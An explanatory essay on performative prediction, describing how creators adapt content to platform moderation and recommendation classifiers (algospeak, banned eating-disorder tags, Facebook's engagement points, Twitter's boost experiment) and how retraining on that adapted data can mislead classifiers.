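# How creators adapt to deployed classifiers, and what retraining then learns

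## What happens when a classifier is retrained on content made for it

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to assign a label or score to new inputs. Online platforms use some classifiers to estimate whether a post breaks a rule, and remove posts that score badly. They use others to estimate how much an audience will like a post, and order their feeds accordingly. Creators notice which posts spread and which disappear, and they change what they make next. Platforms periodically retrain their classifiers on newer posts with newer labels, including posts that creators altered to suit the old classifiers.

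A *creator* here is anyone or anything that makes content a classifier scores, such as a person, a publisher, a political party or a language model. *Adaptation* is any change creators make to their content because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the classifier rewards or removes certain things.

### Once round the loop

A video site might give each upload two scores, one for the chance that it breaks the site's rules and one for the minutes a visitor will spend watching it. Engineers train the models behind these scores on old uploads, fitting them to predict reviewers' verdicts and recorded viewing times with the least error. If no model has run before, these examples come from the *base distribution*, the content and labels that would exist without a deployed model. Such examples are harder to collect once the site deploys its models.

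Next the site deploys the models. It removes uploads with a high risk score or shows them to fewer people, and it puts uploads with a high predicted watch time at the top of the feed. Creators can't see the models, so they infer a rule from view counts, removal notices and how their rivals do, then act on it. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) lists substitutes that TikTok users adopted: "unalive" for "dead", "seggsy" for "sexy" and "leg booty" for "LGBT", along with emojis and spaces inside words. A filter trained on the ordinary spellings has few examples of these.

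The site collects new labels on current content, which is called *relabelling*. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a careful version of this step in CaseLaw, a moderation system that judges new posts by comparing them with a library of labelled cases. Twenty senior moderators built the first library over five rounds, with a double-blind check on a random tenth of the labels in each round. Once the system is running, it stores live cases in a separate log. Moderators audit samples from that log, and a batch may enter the library only if at least 95% of the sampled labels match the moderators' own judgement under the current policy.

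Finally, the engineers retrain the classifier on the new labels and deploy it, and creators again start to infer how it classifies content. In *Performative Prediction* (2021, first released in 2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues remark that practitioners tend to regard this cycle as a tiresome and unavoidable cat-and-mouse game.

### Three changes that look alike in the data

Suppose the video site's old model does badly on this month's uploads. At least three things could have changed, and they need different fixes.

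The simplest change is in which content appears. If *x* is an upload as the classifier receives it and *y* is its label, then P(*x*) describes how often each kind of upload turns up, and P(*y*|*x*) describes which label a given upload deserves. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, illustrate a shift in P(*x*) alone with a car detector trained only on sunny days. Snow makes cars harder to detect but doesn't change which objects are cars. If creators flood the site with ten-second clips, the labels on older clips remain valid and the classifier only needs more examples of the new kind. Content also changes when creators leave. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) analyzes a small model in which creators who get too little exposure may quit. In that model, a niche creator whom one group of viewers especially values is likely to leave,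 as is a creator of poor videos whom viewers don't miss.

A change in meaning is worse, because it makes labels wrong that were right when reviewers gave them. In September 2016 Google announced machine-learning tools against online abuse. On 22 September, users in a thread on /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, proposed to poison such tools by replacing racial slurs with the names of technology companies. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) found that "google" appeared on the board that day at more than five times its normal rate and "Skype" at almost double, and that the burst had died down by 26 September. The campaign hardly showed up on Twitter, where its most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of about 3 million sampled tweets on its busiest day. That count would miss tweets that used the code words without the hashtag.

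Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, searched Twitter for code words. They found "skypes" used to mean Jews in calls for violence, alongside innocent sentences such as "I skype my mom everyday". They labelled 1,048 tweets containing the code words as hateful and 951 as not, and a classifier that used the accompanying words told the two apart with 79% accuracy. A model trained on correctly labelled content from 2015 would have learned that "skype" is harmless. Relabelling every use of the word as hateful would have been no better, because people still used it in its ordinary sense. How one classifies the episode depends partly on the model's input. A filter that classifies single words now needs a different label for the same input, while much of the input to a filter that classifies whole sentences is new.

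Even if the content and its meaning stay the same, the people who supply the labels may change, for example if viewers' tastes follow what the site shows them. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, simulated a recommender whose users' interest in an item moved slightly towards whatever they had just received. Interest that started high rose, and interest that started low fell. Because the simulation assumes that tastes move this way, it illustrates a consequence of that assumption but is not evidence that real viewers behave like this.

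In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare after the first 200, people began to call purplish dots blue. Warning them did not remove the effect, and neither did instructing them to be consistent and paying them for it. In another of the seven studies, people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals once plainly unethical ones had become scarce. If the same effect occurs on the video site, a successful filter makes bad uploads rare and so leads reviewers to reject borderline ones they would once have passed.

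Whether the transfer holds is uncertain. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cite many visual search studies with the opposite result, in which people grow more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. They found that feedback on the judges' answers is critical to which way the standard moves. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies in which the widening appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's, and they trained a small neural network that erred towards the category that had become common. Professional training does not guarantee a steady standard either. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, working moderators rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. A site can therefore expect its reviewers' standard to shift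 with the content they see, but it cannot know the direction in advance.

### Why a correct label does not record a fixed preference

Accurate relabelling does not fully solve this problem, even if reviewers apply the policy faithfully to current uploads. The 95% rule in *Case as Judge* is a sensible test of whether a label fits the case under the policy in force at the time, but it does not test why the case exists or whether a different filter would have led creators to produce different cases.

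The point is easier to see with watch time, where no reviewer can be blamed. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, treats the minutes a visitor spends on a video as having two sources. One is a *stable signal*, such as the video's underlying quality, which does not depend on the deployed model. The other is the model's own prediction, because the site displays a video more prominently when it predicts a long watch. In symbols, the average label for a video *x* is

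α*f\**(*x*) + β*h*(*x*),

where *f\** is the stable signal, α its strength, *h* the prediction of the deployed model, and β the *feedback strength*: how far the label moves when the prediction moves by one unit.

In an invented example, quality accounts for 3 minutes of viewing and β is 0.5. If the model predicts 2 minutes, visitors watch for 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 minutes. If it predicts 6, they watch for 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 minutes. The site has measured both figures correctly, for the same video and the same audience, yet the second is 50% higher. Worse, the prediction of 6 matches the outcome exactly, so an engineer comparing the two would find nothing to correct, even though the video's quality explains only half the minutes. A model whose predictions match the data they help produce is called a *stable point*, because retraining leaves it unchanged. Real feedback may not be additive, but any influence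 of display on viewing produces the same ambiguity.

Creators add to it because they also see the 6 minutes and make more videos of that kind. The next set of labels then describes a supply of videos that the prediction helped create. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) observe that standard recommender designs treat viewers' preferences and the available content as fixed, although the recommender shapes both.

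### Ordinary drift and missing clicks

The data a classifier receives can change because of elections, new slang or school holidays, as well as because creators adapt to the classifier. Machine-learning researchers call all such change *concept drift*. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call the part caused by a deployed model's predictions *performative drift* and the rest *intrinsic*. Both can occur in the same stream, and a conventional drift detector, which raises an alarm when the data change, cannot distinguish them. A site that retrains after an election can expect the new model to suit the new conditions for a while, but when creators have adapted to the old model, retraining gives them a new one to adapt to.

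A second related problem arises when a recommender learns only from clicks on what it chose to show. Pagan and colleagues distinguish this from feedback loops that change people, features or outcomes. In one of their examples, a hiring algorithm receives data on skills only for the candidates the firm hired. This can happen even if no applicant changes anything, because the hiring decision determines which results are observed. On the video site, this problem usually occurs alongside creators' adaptation to the model, but the two have different remedies. Showing visitors a small random share of uploads would supply the missing clicks, but creators would still have made those uploads with the model in mind.

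### The distribution map

The *distribution map* describes how the content and labels on a platform depend on the model it deploys. Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and labels that results from acting on that model's predictions. Conventional machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

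The video site deploys a model θ₀, collects data from D(θ₀), fits a new model θ₁ to those data and deploys it. The problem is that uploads and labels now come from D(θ₁), while the site fitted θ₁ to data from D(θ₀). The site cannot look up D(θ₁) beforehand, because in general it does not know how D depends on the model. It has data only for models it has actually run.

The map covers inputs and labels jointly, so it includes new content, new meanings and new standards among the judges, but it does not separate these changes. In its basic form, it also takes no account of earlier deployments, so deploying the same model in January and again in December must produce the same data. That is a strong assumption, because creators do not forget a trick once they have learned it. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* found that after the burst of September 2016 subsided, the code words remained more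 common on the board than before the burst, as part of its ordinary vocabulary. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, defend the simplification as a virtue and note that other researchers have relaxed it.

The same survey describes two ways a platform can achieve low error when its model influences the data. It can *learn*, by fitting current conditions better, or *steer*, by pushing people towards conditions that are easier to predict. If the video site's creators all settled on one reliable format, its watch-time forecasts would improve, but the site would know no more than before about what its visitors value.

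### Gaming and improvement

Adaptation is sometimes useful. A creator who learns that visitors abandon videos with muffled sound, and buys a better microphone, raises the score by making a better video, which is called *improvement*. Filling the description with popular but irrelevant search terms may raise the score just as much, but this is called *gaming* because it leaves the video unchanged.

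Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by what the creator's action causes. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true label, while improvement changes both. They say that a classifier encourages improvement in a population if the average true label is higher after people respond to the classifier than it was before.

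Applying this definition requires causal knowledge that a platform often lacks. The paper gives the example of a software firm whose classifier favours applicants with many contributions to open-source projects, which leads applicants to contribute more. This is improvement if writing such code makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely happen to write it. The firm's records of past applicants could look the same in either case.

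Miller and colleagues concede that "gaming" carries a moral judgement, usually that of whoever runs the system. When a TikTok user writes "leg booty" for "LGBT", the respelling changes the score but not the video, so by the definition it is gaming. But if the filter was wrong to penalise a video for mentioning LGBT people, the respelling has brought the platform's decision closer to its own stated rules.

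### Where the idea came from

Economists encountered this problem before machine learning researchers did. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a formal answer came only in 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, and Herbert Simon, writing on elections, showed that a forecaster could in principle account for the public's reaction and still publish a forecast that came true, provided that the outcome responded to the forecast without sudden jumps. Machine learning developed largely without this debate, on the assumption that predictions don't affect the process that generates the data.

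Researchers first dropped the assumption for cases where people had an obvious motive to violate it. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) traces *strategic classification* to papers by Brückner and Scheffer in 2011 and by Hardt and colleagues in 2016. These described a game in which the classifier is set first, and the people it rejects then alter their features if doing so is worth it to them. The early models treated these changes as cosmetic. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) write in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that "features change, but true labels do not." Kleinberg and Raghavan then added genuine improvement to the theory. Later work treats cosmetic change and genuine improvement as alternatives open to the same person, and Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with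 Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, start from the observation that people typically choose dishonest changes when these are easier than honest effort.

The 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues grouped these cases under the name *performative prediction*, after the philosophical term for an utterance that does something by being spoken, such as "I promise". Strategic classification became a special case, because self-interested behavior is only one way a deployed model can change the data distribution D(θ). In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give an example in which nobody is trying to manipulate the model. A navigation service recommends the fastest road out of a concert, and so many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest. They compare the strategic cases to Goodhart's law, the maxim from economics that a measure stops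 being a good one when it becomes a target.

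## Finding out how creators adapt to content moderation

We can learn little about how creators adapt from a platform's own enforcement figures. Between April and June 2026, TikTok removed about 188.3 million of the more than 42.2 billion videos published on it (allAfrica, 2026, *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya*). Automated systems detected 97.4% of these violations, and TikTok reinstated about 6.3 million videos after successful appeals. These "global" totals may exclude the United States, because TikTok US releases its own enforcement data (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*).

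Machines caught 97.4% of the violations that TikTok found, but this figure doesn't account for the violations it missed. TikTok reinstated about one video for every 30 it removed, but that isn't the rate of wrongful removal, because some creators with a good case won't appeal. The counts also leave out creators who reword an innocent video before posting it because they fear the filter, and those who reword a harmful video well enough to keep it up. In the previous quarter TikTok removed 184.0 million videos, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 800,000 Videos in Kenya for Platform Violations* (2026). The totals don't show whether the rise of about 2% since then came from more violations or better detection.

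To see how creators reword posts to get past moderation, researchers have had to follow what a community posts after a ban, ask creators what they do, or search large numbers of posts for altered words.

### Banned tags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram stopped returning search results for some hashtags used by communities that present eating disorders as a way of life rather than an illness, and it attached health warnings to others. People could still post the hidden tags. For *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) collected 2.5 million posts from these communities, made between 2011 and 2014, and traced what happened to 17 moderated tags.

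Users replaced the 17 banned tags with 672 variant spellings, about 40 for each original and 107 for one of them, so the fall in use of the banned tags did not show that moderation had worked. The variants also grew more complex over time. Posts with the variants drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals, and they dealt with self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community.

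Georgia Tech's announcement, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, also said in its headline that the ban "makes it worse". Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, explained there that a search had once returned only the tag a person typed, but now brought up dozens of similar tags that Instagram had not banned, and so more posts to like. That is plausible, but the study had no control group of similar users whom Instagram left alone. The members who learned the new spellings may have been the most committed ones, who would have liked and commented more anyway. The data show that people moved to the new spellings and that those who moved were active, but not that the ban caused the extra activity.

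Instagram's filter also differed from a modern one because it was a list of banned search terms, not a classifier. Users could find out whether a tag was on the list by searching for it, so they did not have to infer a rule.

The effect on training data is similar in both cases. Suppose that 1,000 harmful posts appear on a site each day and its classifier catches 900 of them. Creators then switch to tags that the classifier doesn't recognize on 600 of the posts. The classifier still catches 360 of the other 400, but it misses the 600 with new tags, so 640 harmful posts stay up. If the engineers use removed posts as their harmful examples and treat everything else as harmless, each day now adds 360 harmful examples to the training set instead of 900, along with 640 harmful posts marked as safe. The new tags appear only on posts marked safe, so retraining teaches the classifier to treat them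 as evidence that a post is harmless.

User reports may not catch what the filter misses, because people who welcome this content have little reason to report it. Reviewers who search for the old tags will find fewer and fewer posts. Even reviewers who know about the new tags will find few examples of many of them, because the traffic from 17 tags is now spread across 672 spellings. When the use of a banned term falls, it is therefore worth checking what else the same accounts have started to write and reviewing a random sample of the posts that the filter let through.

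Harmful examples can be missing for simpler reasons too. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) traced hateful videos that spread through TikTok's shared sounds and found that few disappeared, even when the hate was explicit.

### Harmless videos on TikTok

The Instagram users were avoiding a restriction aimed at them, but many TikTok creators alter words even though, as far as they can tell, they have broken no rule. Users and researchers call any rewording meant to get past automated moderation *algospeak*. In 2022, Klug, Steen and Yurechko compiled a list of 70 altered terms, searched TikTok for people who used them, and interviewed 19 creators they found this way (*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, 2023). The group included sex educators, LGBTQ+ creators and someone who posted about books.

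Most of the 19 creators had received at least one notice from TikTok that they had broken its rules, for instance on harassment, dangerous acts or nudity. TikTok had removed videos, temporarily blocked some creators from uploading and banned some accounts. The researchers report that all these notices concerned benign content. One queer creator used an anti-gay slur in the reclaimed sense, as some gay people do among themselves, and TikTok removed the videos as hate speech. The creator who posted about books started to disguise the word "murder" when discussing murders in fiction.

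Five creators also believed that TikTok had *shadowbanned* them, meaning it had shown their videos to fewer people without telling them. Three others were less sure and thought that creators sometimes blame a shadowban when a video gets fewer views than they had hoped. One of the three called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

The researchers recruited only people who already altered words, so these interviews are good evidence of why people do it but not of how many do. Nearly all of the 19 creators lived in the United States or Britain, and 16 were white. The claim that their videos were harmless is based on what the creators themselves said, and the paper reports no check against TikTok's records.

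If the accounts are right, past moderation decisions make poor labels. A platform might remove a sex educator's plainly worded lesson, then leave it up when the educator reposts it with one word spelled differently. Engineers who use past decisions as labels would then have the same lesson in their training set twice, once as a violation and once as acceptable. A classifier trained on such pairs will put weight on the spelling, which has nothing to do with whether the lesson breaks a rule. A successful appeal would correct the first label, but rewording may well be quicker.

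Creators can keep adapting after a classifier is retrained on the altered words. One interviewee switched to emojis because they believed TikTok had learned to read altered spellings, and others used gestures. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) also describes TikTok users who combine several media to disguise a meaning. The Instagram study looked at written tags, so it would have missed all of these tactics, as will a classifier that reads only text.

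Some creators enjoyed the jokes that algospeak made possible, but six said that this did not make up for the frustration of having to use it. A sex educator complained of spending more time dodging the moderation system than making content that was "genuine and helpful". An overcautious filter can therefore make legitimate videos worse without removing any of them, and a platform that only counts removals will miss this harm.

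### Rules that creators believe in

It is unclear whether the filters that creators fear exist. In a BBC article republished by The Star (2025), a YouTube spokesperson says the site has no list of banned or restricted words. Meta and TikTok told the BBC much the same, though the BBC thought the truth was more complicated. Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill "unalive"*, suggests that people may write "unalive" only because they believe platforms punish "dead" and "kill", and that nobody is willing to find out.

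This reluctance can let a false belief persist. A creator who alters a word and gets the usual number of views does not learn whether the ordinary word would have reduced them. If everyone in a genre avoids the ordinary word, nobody produces the evidence that would correct the belief.

In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) measured this practice in Chinese film summaries, videos in which a narrator retells a film over clips from it. The plots often involve killings and police. Creators caption the narration on screen, so the narrator can say the ordinary word while the caption shows an altered one.

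Zhao gathered 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels and extracted the captions with image-recognition software. Zhao then used the language model GPT-4o to find words in which Latin letters replaced Chinese characters, checked its suggestions by hand, and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. Zhao used the dictionary to count how often each term appeared in its altered and ordinary forms. The count left out other disguises, such as emojis, so the true rates of disguise are higher.

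Almost 80% of the channels altered words at least occasionally, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Creators usually left even the most sensitive words unaltered, changing those to do with killing in 5.5% of uses, poison and drugs in 4.3%, and death in 3.2%. The practice also seemed steady, since Zhao found no consistent change from month to month in the main topics. The variants on Instagram had kept growing more complex, but most of Zhao's channels dated only from 2024, which left little time for a trend to show.

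The words creators altered are the best evidence that they were following rules they had inferred. Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best". Almost none of these videos contained an advertisement, yet creators altered words such as "first" and "most" 10,082 times, more often than words on any other topic except killing and death. Most of the videos came from people who also published on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Liang Li, a Douyin vice president, had said that the platform's restriction applied only to e-commerce, and had dismissed the circulating lists of sensitive words as rumours.

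Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation matter, rather than what platforms actually moderate. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because some of the creators' caution may be justified. Outsiders cannot inspect Douyin's filter, and the denial comes from the company that runs it. Still, creators altered the word "first" even in the plot of a film, where it is hard to see why a filter would penalize it.

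Money had an unexpected effect. Zhao thought that creators with an advertiser to please would be more careful, but videos with a paid advertisement inside them had an alteration rate 1.3 percentage points lower than other videos, allowing for the length of the captions and the channel's popularity. For the 189 most frequently altered words the gap was 3.1 points. (The paper's text calls this second gap an increase, but the coefficient it reports is negative.)

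The pattern also varied by topic. Zhao compared the videos that carried advertisements with others that the same channels posted on the same day:

| Topic | Altered, with an advertisement | Altered, same day without one |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives ("first", "most") | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Blood | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Police | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Poison and drugs | 2.6% | 5.4% |

Creators were more careful with superlatives exactly where the advertising law applies, which suggests that they respond to real rules when they know them. Zhao could not explain why they were less careful about police and drugs. Only 498 videos contained an advertisement, so the differences may not appear in a larger sample.

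Commercial tools that check a text for risky words before posting give some idea of which words people think are risky, but they are a poor guide to which ones creators alter. Zhao ran a 5% sample of the captions through two of these tools. Together they flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, about 36%, and they raised thousands of warnings about words that creators had left alone.

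When creators act on false beliefs of this kind, they can change the classifier and make those beliefs less false. Suppose that 1,000 posts use the word "kill" and 100 of them, or 10%, are threats. If 600 of the 900 harmless users switch to "unalive" and the people making threats don't, 100 of the remaining 400 posts, or 25%, are threats. A classifier retrained on these posts will treat "kill" as a stronger sign of a threat, and the creators who avoided the word will have been right to do so. At the rate in Zhao's data, where creators altered about 5.5% of such words, the share would rise only from 10% to about 10.6%. The effect becomes serious only if most harmless users stop using the ordinary word.

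Creators may avoid some subjects entirely instead of using altered words for them. Zhao's dictionary contained almost no terms for China's leaders or LGBTQ subjects, and Zhao suspects that creators avoided these subjects because they expected severe penalties. A training set built from their videos would contain no examples of these subjects, harmless or harmful, and nothing in it would show that they were missing.

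### Habits that move to other platforms

Zhao's videos came from YouTube, but the creators were probably worried about moderation on Chinese platforms instead. Of the 96 channels, 73 also existed on Douyin with the same name and content, usually with many more followers there. Zhao infers that creators altered the captions for Chinese platforms and then uploaded the same videos to YouTube. When people post one version everywhere, the strictest platform influences its content the most.

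This is good evidence that altered content moves between platforms, but weaker evidence that creators' habits do, because creators can repost a finished video without having formed a habit. One could test for a habit by comparing these channels with similar ones that had only ever published on YouTube. Zhao did not do this and could not establish which platform's filter, if any, had prompted the changes.

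New text that people write elsewhere is better evidence. In an interview published by the University of Illinois, a linguist reports that "unalive" is easy to find on Twitter and that some other self-censored words have spread from TikTok to offline use. The linguist Adam Aleksic told Reuters, in an interview carried by the Nation, about children who write school essays about Hamlet contemplating "unaliving" himself. School essays don't go through a content filter, so the word has apparently become ordinary vocabulary for these children. Neither linguist gives a count, and a few striking examples cannot show how common this is.

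A platform's data therefore depend on other companies' models as well as its own. YouTube's distribution map takes only YouTube's model into account, but some of what creators post there depends on what they think Douyin's model does. If YouTube switched off its filter, creators would still upload altered captions. An engineer who assumed that every altered word was a response to YouTube's filter would overestimate the filter's effect, and might relax it to get rid of the altered words, with little result.

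### Harmless and harmful posts with the same disguise

News organisations alter words too. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, says that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. She says her team now changes the spelling of sensitive words to keep its reporting up. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes far-right accounts on TikTok using coded language to get past moderation. Disguised words may therefore appear in both news reports about extremism and extremist propaganda, in each case to avoid being flagged or removed.

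Algospeak is harder to deal with than the use of "skype" as a slur, because people who used "skype" harmlessly weren't trying to avoid a filter. With algospeak, both harmless and harmful authors are, so a disguised word is not evidence that a post is harmful. A platform that treats disguise as suspicious will catch the sex educators and journalists who adopted it because the platform had wrongly removed their work.

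The label a disguised word gets depends on which posts reviewers happen to see first. Suppose 100 posts contain a new disguised word, and 90 are harmless and 10 harmful. If reviewers mainly see posts that users have reported, most of their examples may come from the harmful 10, and the retrained classifier will learn to remove the other 90 as well. If they mainly see popular educational videos, it will learn that the word is safe and let the harmful 10 through. Reviewers can avoid both errors by labelling each post in context, provided the classifier also receives enough of that context to tell the posts apart.

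Creators sometimes disguise a topic with an ordinary phrase. The Daily Dot reported that in 2025, TikTok users who suspected the platform of suppressing videos of protests began calling the protests "music festivals". A classifier that learned to connect the phrase with protests would have to distinguish protest videos from videos of real festivals, whether or not TikTok had suppressed anything.

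Creators can only disguise a message so far, because their audience still has to understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, found that heavier alteration generally made false claims about COVID-19 harder for seven language models to detect but also harder for them to decipher, though they did not test human readers. Marzano's team avoids substitute words because a term that one group knows may mean nothing to another. A post aimed at a wide public must therefore use a disguise that many people can read, and a platform can find reviewers among them. A small group can use a private code instead, and the platform may not employ any reviewer who can read it.

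## Finding out how creators adapt to recommendation

Recommenders affect creators mostly by determining how many people see their work, so creators have little to disguise but have a reason to make more of whatever reaches people. Platforms occasionally tell them what to stop making. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Meta said people whose accounts it had stopped recommending could ask for a review or "stop posting this kind of content for a period of time". Usually creators have to work out what reaches people from the figures on their own posts, as publishers and political parties did after Facebook changed its News Feed in 2018.

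### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal of the company's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that found passive viewing worse for well-being than contact with other people. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, reports that staff also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and they feared that people would eventually leave.

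Facebook called the new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted these points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers, but not according to whether a comment was friendly or angry. It ranked posts in the News Feed to encourage as much of this interaction as possible.

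That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook by email. A BuzzFeed list mocking 21 remarks that white people supposedly make had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments had counted as significant, they would have earned 480,000 points before the adjustment. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers, and Peretti wrote that the staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had a stake in the matter, because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

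Political parties described the same pressure. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers wrote in an internal report that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and that the team explicitly attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told the researchers they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

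Facebook's stated aim was to strengthen bonds between friends and family. A party that insults its rivals to get comments raises its score without serving that aim, so the shift was gaming, regardless of how it affected the party's vote.

The company publicly defended the change as a way to improve people's experience by favouring posts that inspire interactions, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a reasonable answer, but the accusation in the internal report was much narrower and concerned how parties wrote their posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting that point when he said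 that people will exploit any such optimization in some ways, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage.

That team concentrated on "downstream MSI", a component of the ranking that raised a post's position if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening the component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed extending it to other subjects. Stepanov wrote in a memo on the meeting that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

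The reversal was a chance to check the parties' account. If the ranking had made the Polish party more negative, weakening the reward should have undone some of that shift. Hagey and Horwitz report how the change affected false content but not whether any party made its posts less negative.

### How far to trust the Polish figure

The 80% figure is an estimate by a party's own staff, which Facebook's researchers passed on. Nobody compared the party with a similar one unaffected by the new ranking. Poland held local elections in October 2018, and parties may attack each other more during a campaign regardless of Facebook's ranking. A party that has become nastier also has a reason to blame someone else. But the staff knew why they had changed their posts, the admission was unflattering, and parties in several countries gave similar accounts. Creators probably did adapt to the ranking, but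 the size of the shift is uncertain.

*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. It examined what happened when the Chinese platform Weibo began to pay users for annotations that correct false posts. The average quality of annotations rose from 3.27 to 3.52 on a five-point scale, but the researchers' forecast of quality without the payments was also 3.52. Users did write more annotations than expected. The Polish figure has no such forecast, so some of the rise from 50% to 80% might have happened anyway.

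Other evidence from the period concerns what spread on Facebook rather than what people made. The tracking company NewsWhip found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics, according to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019). A ranking can do this by showing people different articles, even if the supply of articles stays the same. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States. In the first half of 2019, total shares of local Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones, even though the Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought the ranking might be responsible but found it difficult to be sure. The share counts do not show whether the Republicans had begun to write differently.

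The distinction matters for retraining because a change in supply can look like a change in taste. Suppose a party publishes 100 posts a month. Half are positive and get 20 comments each, and half are negative and get 60 each, for a total of 4,000 comments. If the party moves to 80% negative posts, the total rises to 5,200, and the share of comments on negative posts rises from 75% to 92%. Readers are responding to each kind of post as they did before, but an engineer who takes comments as a measure of what people want would see growing demand for negative posts. Some of those comments may also come from people who object to the posts. The model also has only 20 positive posts a month to learn from instead of 50.

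Engineers can create the same confusion. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform whose "sleep reminder" campaign increased late-night use. The platform's recommender keeps learning from how users respond to such campaigns.

### Attention and the number of posts

Experiments can separate the effect of attention from the effect of elections, because a platform can choose at random who receives more attention. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes an experiment that Twitter ran on 4.9 million users in September 2021. Twitter's recommender gave each tweet a score for how likely a given reader was to engage with it. For about two weeks, Twitter multiplied this score by 16 for tweets by a random third of the users, which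 moved those tweets up other people's feeds, and changed nothing for the other two thirds. Users could not see which group they were in, only how many likes, retweets and replies they got.

Boosted users received an average of 724 of these responses, against 269 in the control group. But the median was 8 in both groups, so most of the gain went to a few users. Over the following two weeks, boosted users spent about six minutes (1%) longer on Twitter than the control group.

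Six minutes spread over the 456 additional responses is 0.8 seconds per response. The researchers preferred a model that lets the effect differ between users, which gives an average of 8.4 seconds per response. The two figures may differ because the accounts that gained hundreds of responses cared least about one more. The most responsive 1% of users added an average of 2.4 minutes per response. They tended to have older accounts and more followers but to use Twitter on fewer days, which suggests that attention can bring back people who have become less active. Users also wrote about one more tweet for every 24 additional responses.

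These results do not predict what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Twitter boosted only about 0.8% of its active users. If it had multiplied everybody's scores by 16, every feed would have kept its old order.

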